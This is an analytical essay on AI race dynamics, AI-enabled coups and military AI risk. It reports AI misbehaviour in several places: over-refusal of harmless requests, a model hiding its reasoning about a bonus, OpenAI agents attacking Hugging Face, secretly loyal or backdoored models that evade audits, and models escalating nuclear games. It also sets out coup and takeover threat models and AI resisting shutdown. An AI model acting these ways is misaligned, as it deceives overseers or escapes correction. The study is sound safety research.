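President Trump refused to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' fears "a hoax". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies, including Amodei and Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes steps involving internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, all of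 which a company could take without slowing down.

China also rejected Amodei's proposal, though for different reasons. Amodei had called for both a slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to computing power. Her question is fair, because Amodei was asking China to accept a limit on its speed while it remained behind.

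Conitzer's game assumes that both players agree on d, but Trump's refusal suggests that he thinks d is tiny. A player who estimates d at 1/4 will start whatever the other does. If a second project adds no risk, a rival who estimates d at 3/2 then does best by starting too, even though it would have preferred that nobody did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls a similar problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did.

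David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and Trump's former AI adviser, objected that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anybody's permission. Whether he is right depends largely on whether each company adds separately to the total risk. If not, a company that stops alone achieves little. But the damage so far has come from particular companies' systems, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that stops does remove some of this kind of risk, so the case for acting alone is stronger than companies imply when they call for coordination.

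### What the companies did

Companies did slow down a little on their own. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before a limited release, and that its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September. Amodei had wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, but Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for one or for legislation. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow.

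These delays are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody gives up anything unless others do too. But the delays are short, and smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the postponement and will make up some of the lost time.

Caution can also serve a company's business interests. Sacks pointed out that companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and he suspected them of seeking rules that would shut out newer competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took this as a sign that AI leaders were not sincere, but it could equally show that they were. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and notes that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to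 impose it.

Share offerings test that sincerity, because investors pay for growth. Altman said on 12 September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, and that it could do its safety work better as a private company. This was a smaller concession than it seemed, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call...*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any share offering in history. It announced its postponement 11 days later, after investors had paid. Its next delay may be harder to defend now that it has public shareholders.

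Musk's rival Anthropic is also a major customer of his data centres, so his support for Amodei wasn't entirely independent. But a slowdown would do little to help him sell computing power, which makes his support a little more credible.

### Must the careful stay ahead?

Many people in AI companies accept that racing is dangerous but think careful developers should lead anyway. Amodei, who makes this case most fully, argues that if democracies stop, authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. In his view, US companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and a wider lead would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

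Leading is also supposed to make other companies safer, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This account is self-serving, but there is some evidence for it. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

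*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between teams to build AI. When all teams' abilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. The leading team therefore tends to take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

A lead only helps if the leader uses it for safety. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones on average. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. And a lead over China does little to relieve the pressure between American companies, whose leads over each other are much smaller.

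*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing is not in a country's interest, because it makes rivals more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than people expect. A country that announces that the winner takes everything gives its rivals a reason to believe that too. A country that is falling behind might also be tempted to attack the leader's project before it succeeds.

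Suppose we add the fear of losing to Conitzer's game, so that a player who stays out while the rival starts loses an extra 1 by falling under the rival's power. Suppose also that each start gains the starter 1 and does damage d of 3/2 to both players, and that damages add up. If the rival starts, a player loses 5/2 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it makes sense to join. But if the rival stays out, a player who starts still ends up 1/2 worse off than if nobody had started. Fear of a rival is therefore a good reason to join a dangerous race but a poor reason to start one. American companies are currently in front. Their best reply is that they can't tell whether China has already started, or would start regardless, and that following from behind may be too late.

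ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the US may lose less by slowing down than people assume, because Chinese developers gain a good deal from following closely. For instance, they can train on the outputs of American models or buy the same training data later at a lower price. The think tank IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but that copying American models closes about half of that gap. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese developers would have that much less to copy.

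If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives American companies a 13-month lead, each doubling gives them a little over three months. They could therefore halve the computing power they use and lose only about three months of their lead.

Both estimates come from a period when people did most AI research, so they may not hold once AI does most of it. China also appears to be closest to the United States in autonomous coding, the skill that matters most for automating that research. Holding back releases would preserve the American lead without slowing work inside American companies, which could keep using their models to help build new ones. Cutting computing power would slow that work but also shrink the lead.

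## How a small group of people could use AI to seize power

Holding back new models might protect an American lead, but it would also leave the strongest AI in the hands of a few executives and officials. If one of them wanted to rule, an AI that did what that person asked could cause a catastrophe without being misaligned.

### The power to refuse

Seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity and telephones working. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

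Suppose that a plot needs 200 people and that each has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to 82%. In practice, soldiers' decisions depend on what other soldiers do, which is why plotters try to look as if they have already won, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

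An AI system might refuse an order too. But copies of one model will probably respond to the same order similarly, so 190 copies are a smaller obstacle than 190 people. A soldier who refuses can also warn others, whereas none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They expect plotters to rely on AI staff that obey one leader, on models with hidden loyalties, or on sole access to the most capable systems.

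### AI staff that obey one leader

A head of government or a military commander could seize power by replacing people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader would need legal authority over an institution, AI that can do the institution's work, and control over whose instructions the AI follows. Today the main obstacle is that AI cannot do most of the work of an army or a ministry, so a leader would still need people to carry out an illegal order, and they could refuse.

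Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but in a rapid transition AI could replace them before a legislature has decided whom military AI should obey. Competition with a rival state would give the leader a publicly acceptable reason to hurry. Each replacement might look like an efficiency measure, and the soldiers who would have refused could be gone before anyone ordered them to take part. The leader would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

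AI staff may favour their boss even if nobody tells them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models from different developers advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials, the forecast fell $30,000 short, so cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus. In the other half, the company was already on course to reach the target. They told every model to be objective, and they varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

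When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the investment, and models that reported to the auditor recommended cutting 4.3 points more. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to loyalty, but it is only borderline significant. A follow-up test, in which every model reported to the chief executive, gives clearer evidence of loyalty. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. When the investment had no effect on the bonus, the models showed no such tendency.

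Helping a chief executive earn a bonus is far less serious than helping with a coup, and the models So and Imas tested were already old when they published. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus, so developers can probably avoid the problem. But in one trial a model wrote in its reasoning that the bonus should not drive the decision, then recommended the cut without mentioning the bonus. A board that read only the recommendation would have taken it for ordinary business advice.

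### Loyalties hidden inside a model

An executive at an AI company has no authority over soldiers, but the company's models may end up running the systems that soldiers use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup for whoever trained them. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. They report that one publicly deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This could as easily be an accident of training as deliberate, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

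To make a model secretly loyal, a plotter would need access to the training process and a model capable of pursuing somebody's interests on its own. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes such loyalty from a simple backdoor, in which a chosen phrase triggers a chosen behaviour. Backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher working alone planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safety rules. A loyalty useful for a coup would have to work without a trigger phrase, in situations the plotter had not foreseen, and the model would have to hide it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but the Hugging Face attack a month after they published suggests that the gap may be smaller than they thought.

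Colleagues are another obstacle to making a model secretly loyal to a small group. Many engineers handle the data and code behind a frontier model, and any of them could notice tampering. That protection weakens as AI takes over writing and reviewing code, as it is already doing at Anthropic. If AI also prepared the training data for the next model, one loyal model could make its successors loyal too, and very few people would be in a position to notice.

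### Sole access to the strongest models

A small group could also gain an advantage by using models that nobody else has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that only senior people in an AI company or a government could have access to models with superhuman ability in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Those people would need a lead over everyone else and a way to use the models without their colleagues asking questions.

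AI companies currently have only short leads over their competitors, and they have to sell their best models to pay for the next ones. But a lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, a company five weeks ahead of its nearest competitor would be ahead by about a year of progress at today's pace. It could also use its models internally long before selling them. Chan and colleagues note that developers use new systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

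Building on this, Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that courts, parliaments, competing companies and rival branches of government can check one another only as long as none of them can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. A group with much better AI could anticipate a court challenge, tailor its persuasion to the few people whose votes matter, and act before an investigation finished. The same reasoning applies between states, where a modest technical lead could become a decisive military one.

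It is unclear how large a lead this would take. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give institutions time to respond, and that the spread of capable models to other actors could preserve checks on power. A plan also needs people to carry it out. An executive with the world's best AI strategist but no soldiers is in a weaker position than a president with a decent one and a loyal army, so sole access looks most dangerous when combined with one of the other two routes.

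### One project or several

Some measures that would reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI would also make a coup easier. For example, if one small group decides when to train AI and when to stop, developers don't have to race each other, but the group holds enormous power, as in the happier ending of *AI 2027*.

The risk of a small group using AI to seize power is most acute in proposals for a single government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across intellectual work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if such a project replaced the competing companies.

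Merging Western AI projects into one would reduce the pressure on developers to cut corners to beat each other, and it would leave fewer systems to protect from theft. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the results, so the effect on the international race is unclear. Companies also compete on safety to some extent, and a merger would remove that incentive.

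Centralising AI development in a single project would much more clearly make it easier to seize power. Competing companies employ people with the skill to expose a competitor's misconduct, and competition forces them to sell good models to everyone else. A single project would have neither constraint. It would also work closely with a government led by one president, merging two centres of power that might have resisted each other. Hidden loyalties would be easier to plant in its models because fewer independent experts could find them. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and advises against being very confident of the opposite.

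*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Internal auditors would be separate from the people managing the risks. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves, and dissenters could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The project would also plan for dangers including a power grab from within.

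These features would give people inside the project back some of their power to refuse. Forethought objects that nothing forces a project to keep its own checks once it is powerful enough to ignore them. A company that stops selling its models loses its income, whereas a government project that stops sharing its models only breaks a rule. This objection is hard to answer, although it also applies to any company that gets far enough ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world, and would hand power back only if it chose to.

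An international AGI project would divide control among several governments, making it harder for any one of them to seize power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, but lists concentration of power among the main concerns about it, along with bureaucracy and worse decisions.

### Would rule by people be better than rule by AI?

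People who would trust a small group with advanced AI because the group would keep it under control assume that the group would rule better than a misaligned AI. Davidson (2025) doubts this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson first compares a typical future AI system with a randomly chosen person. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and can watch a model far more closely than society watches a person. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than people do on average.

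However, an AI or a person that seizes the world is unlikely to be average, so the average case is not the relevant one. If an AI did so, its training must have failed in some way, and future AI systems could have a wider range of values than people do, including some very bad ones. Davidson replies that a takeover would mostly show that the AI would not accept correction, and that its training could still have given it fairly decent goals. A person who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, traits he thinks are less likely in an AI. He concedes that a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat people.

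He also thinks an AI capable of taking over would be less likely to make a disastrous blunder, although a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid blunders too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson acknowledges that future models will get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success, and relatively little from training in good character, so their goals may have little value to anybody. This weakness in his argument looks more serious now that OpenAI has traced its agents' cheating to their training.

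One reader of the LessWrong copy of the note thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it turns out to be hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to seize power and how bad its goals would be. Another argued that models trained by reward often learn goals quite different from those their developers wanted, and that an AI takeover is therefore much more likely to end in human extinction, which hardly any capable person wants.

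The other side replied that nobody has ever held enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people to fight, farm and administer for them, but a ruler who could replace everyone with machines would not. The first side answered that most of what people want, even being feared, involves other people, and that a terrible regime, unlike extinction, can still end.

The best reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI one is that society might later recover, but the chance of this may be smaller than history suggests. Regimes have often fallen when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, and a regime installed with AI's help would depend on far fewer of them. Even so, a small chance of recovery is better than none, and Davidson's case depends heavily on AI goals being fairly decent, which the evidence since he wrote gives less reason to expect.

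A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise it. If so, a coup attempt mainly reduces the chance that nobody takes over, instead of replacing an AI takeover with a human one. Plotters who understood this would have a selfish reason to hesitate, since they could lose power to the AI.

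### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, and some developers have written similar rules. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's statement that its models should not erode civic participation.

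Martorell and colleagues also tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond when a user asks for help in gaining power. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which nobody else lost power and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from somebody. They refused 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society, so they gave at least some help with most of these. The requests were short, covered areas such as wealth and status as well as government, and did not specify any illegal method, so the results are weak evidence of how models would respond to a detailed plan for a coup. Refusal rates varied a great deal between models, and a plotter would use a permissive one.

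Insiders can get around an AI company's rules more easily than customers can. OpenAI was running its models without the safeguards it usually applies to customers when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule protects against a company's own leaders only if it applies to the versions they use and someone else can check that it does.

Telling AI to obey the law would not be enough to prevent a takeover, because a ruler may first change the law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models from seven families declined 75% of harmless requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Models like that might refuse to join an openly illegal coup, but would then refuse to help people resist the new regime.

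An AI trained to judge whether orders are legitimate could decide that an order to shut down is illegitimate, because it is misaligned or simply mistaken. A safer rule would let the model refuse to take part in a power grab but forbid it to resist being shut down or corrected, though this would not stop the plotters from using a different model.

Audits for hidden loyalties are still at the research stage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician in certain situations, then tried to detect this by questioning them. Knowing whom a model favoured helped the auditors, but they still usually failed to tell these models from ordinary ones. Inspecting the training data worked better, but only the developer can give auditors access to it, and a plotter inside the company might control that access. Monitoring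 a model in use could limit the damage, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that somebody with access to the training process could also tamper with the monitor. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences seriously underdeveloped, from securing the computers to monitoring finished models, and doubt that market incentives alone will fix this.

The remaining safeguard is to give several independent parties access to the strongest models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's model would not affect all of them. Access is now spread mainly because companies compete, but competition does not give outsiders access to the models that companies keep to themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic came closest to providing that access, but Anthropic controlled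 how much of the assessment the public could read.

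## Military decisions and the risk of war

Companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so a foreign government can only guess what those models can do. If it believes that a rapid AI transition is about to make a rival unbeatable, it may attack while it still can. War could also start by accident if commanders use AI to decide faster and approve a mistaken recommendation that they had the authority to reject.

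### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer because it could strike back even after a surprise attack, using submarines that are hard to find and mobile launchers that keep moving. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI might locate both, or design a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to act at once. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of an intelligence explosion could prompt rivals to threaten or launch a pre-emptive attack.

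People have considered preventive attacks on rivals before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so fear of a rival's rise does not always lead to war.

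Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They want to use this fear as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, it could lose control of the AI and put everyone at risk, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it got that far, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers are already in this position.

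They describe a ladder of possible attacks, each more serious than the one before.

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and breaks into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power plants, or deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants |
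| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep any conflict from escalating. They recommend that states develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. States would also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. They would agree not to bury data centres for protection, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and the largest would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

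### What would trigger an attack?

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it is much harder to tell when an AI project has become intolerable than to recognise a nuclear explosion. For the threat to work, he argues, each government must believe that superintelligence is close, that its rivals believe this too, and that those rivals would escalate to stop it. A president who calls fears about AI a hoax may not expect anybody to go to war over them. Mowshowitz also points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

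American strategists have begun to consider such attacks without settling what would justify one. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called on the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force could stop China from reaching AGI first. The report features in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). Jacob Stokes of CNAS said US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented this as a proposal for military strikes. A government that read only the summary would think worse of American intentions than the report warranted.

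Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any given month that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. An agency detects 90% of such cases, but also raises an alarm in 10% of the months when nothing is wrong. About 84% of its alarms would then be false. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the rival is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. If most of the acceleration comes from software, as Chan and colleagues expect, a rival could pull ahead without building any new facilities.

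Mowshowitz expects sabotage to cause a delay of a few months at best, and isn't sure what that would achieve. In a rapid transition it could achieve a great deal, because a few months could then bring as much progress as years do at today's rate. But the victim would see that the saboteur had gained, and might mistake a defensive act for an attempt to win the race.

As a rough calculation, suppose a government thinks that falling under a rival's power would be as bad as a major war. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would give it a decisive lead, s the chance that an attack on the project would prevent this, and w the chance that the attack would start a major war. Attacking then makes sense only if q × s is greater than w. If q is 30% and s is 50%, the government would accept a risk of war of up to 15%. If s is only 10%, because the rival would soon recover, the limit falls to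 3%. The threat of sabotage deters best when sabotage is effective and unlikely to start a war, but those conditions also make it tempting to sabotage projects that pose little danger.

Better security could increase the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models from terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this security would also have to be weak enough for rival governments to get in, as the lower steps of the ladder require. If projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could only threaten them with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Mowshowitz thinks that missile attacks on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps even nuclear war.

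Deterrence still has some merit. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree that deterrence would slow AI development, but rate its risk of war as high. They rate the risk under an international halt as low, though a halt is the policy they favour. The deterrence proposal is more convincing as a warning that rivals would interfere with a national project to dominate AI than as a way of keeping the peace, which would require both sides to recognise the same danger at about the same time.

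### The school at Minab

AI can also contribute to disaster when militaries use it for routine wartime tasks. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45am, an hour into the operation, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and a United Nations fact-finding mission later cited that toll, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Other accounts put the number of children at 123 or more.

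The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018.

Most of what is known about how the Iranian school became a target comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a series of missed chances. The main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff at US Central Command then entered the site, with its old label, into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. Maven cut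 much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information, though the officials could not say why.

The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. If a reviewer needs half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets, roughly the number that forces struck on the first day, would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over six working days, but one person would need more than 60. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake, although half an hour with recent satellite images might have been enough.

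The parties still dispute who was responsible. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The US government says it does not target civilians and its investigation continues. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

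Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that nothing in the available reporting shows AI choosing the school by itself. If the officials' account is right, people had authority over the strike but lacked the information and time to use that authority well, and automation bias made them less likely to look for the missing information.

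The hurry was also largely a choice. The strike was part of an opening attack that the United States and Israel had planned, against a site that had been in the same place for years. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Speed did not bring the intended victory: O'Connor reports that the attackers had struck 13,000 targets within a month, yet the war was still going on in November.

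Armies made such mistakes long before they had AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that these mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. AI might also help prevent it. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to reject a target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The most important change is to give a person or a machine the job of looking for such reasons.

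### A false report about a Chinese ship

The strike on Minab happened in a war that had already begun, but another AI-assisted mistake that spring nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. One source called the report "entirely false".

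According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

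The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Commanders know that a chatbot can be wrong, but this answer reached them in the format of documents they usually trust. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the US government has no single standard for checking intelligence that AI helped produce.

CNN's account is based on unnamed sources, and the military did not comment. Boarding the ship might have caused nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis. People caught the error because ships are slow and somebody decided to check. A country that believes missiles are on their way would have only minutes to check.

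### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Some researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises by having them play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced their intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options that ranged from surrender to thermonuclear war. Payne described the options in words without numbering them, so the models had to work out which were more aggressive. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the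 action was accidental.

New Scientist reported that in 95% of the models' games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. These results raise doubts about MAIM, which relies on credible threats to make rivals stop, although language models may respond to threats differently from governments.

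The models' results changed greatly when the scenario set a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. The exact win rates mean little because there were so few games. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. An army that tested such a model without time pressure could badly misjudge the advice the model would give in an emergency.

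Earlier experiments with weaker models had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the scenario was framed. The models in these studies are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

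Role-play is poor evidence of what a government would do. No lives were at stake in the games, and the models had presumably read a great deal of fiction and strategy in which crises escalate. Each of Payne's games also ended with a winner, while the best result of a real nuclear crisis may be one with no winner. Only models played, so the study cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. The games are better evidence about the kind of advice a model might give. If a staff officer's wording or a mention of a deadline can change that advice, a leader who receives only the recommendation cannot know how much it depended on the way the question was asked.

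### Petrov's doubt

The best-known argument for keeping a person in the decision chain is based on what Stanislav Petrov did shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors, who would have had to advise the Soviet leadership before the missiles arrived, about half an hour after launch. Relations with the United States were terrible because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

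Petrov reported a false alarm. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although he later said the rules required him to rely on the computer. He was never certain he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

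Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might well have doubted the warning, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But he had a source of information independent of the satellites, and an idea of what a real attack would look like. A duty officer today might have neither if AI had already merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. Petrov also thought his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have passed the warning on, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty that night.

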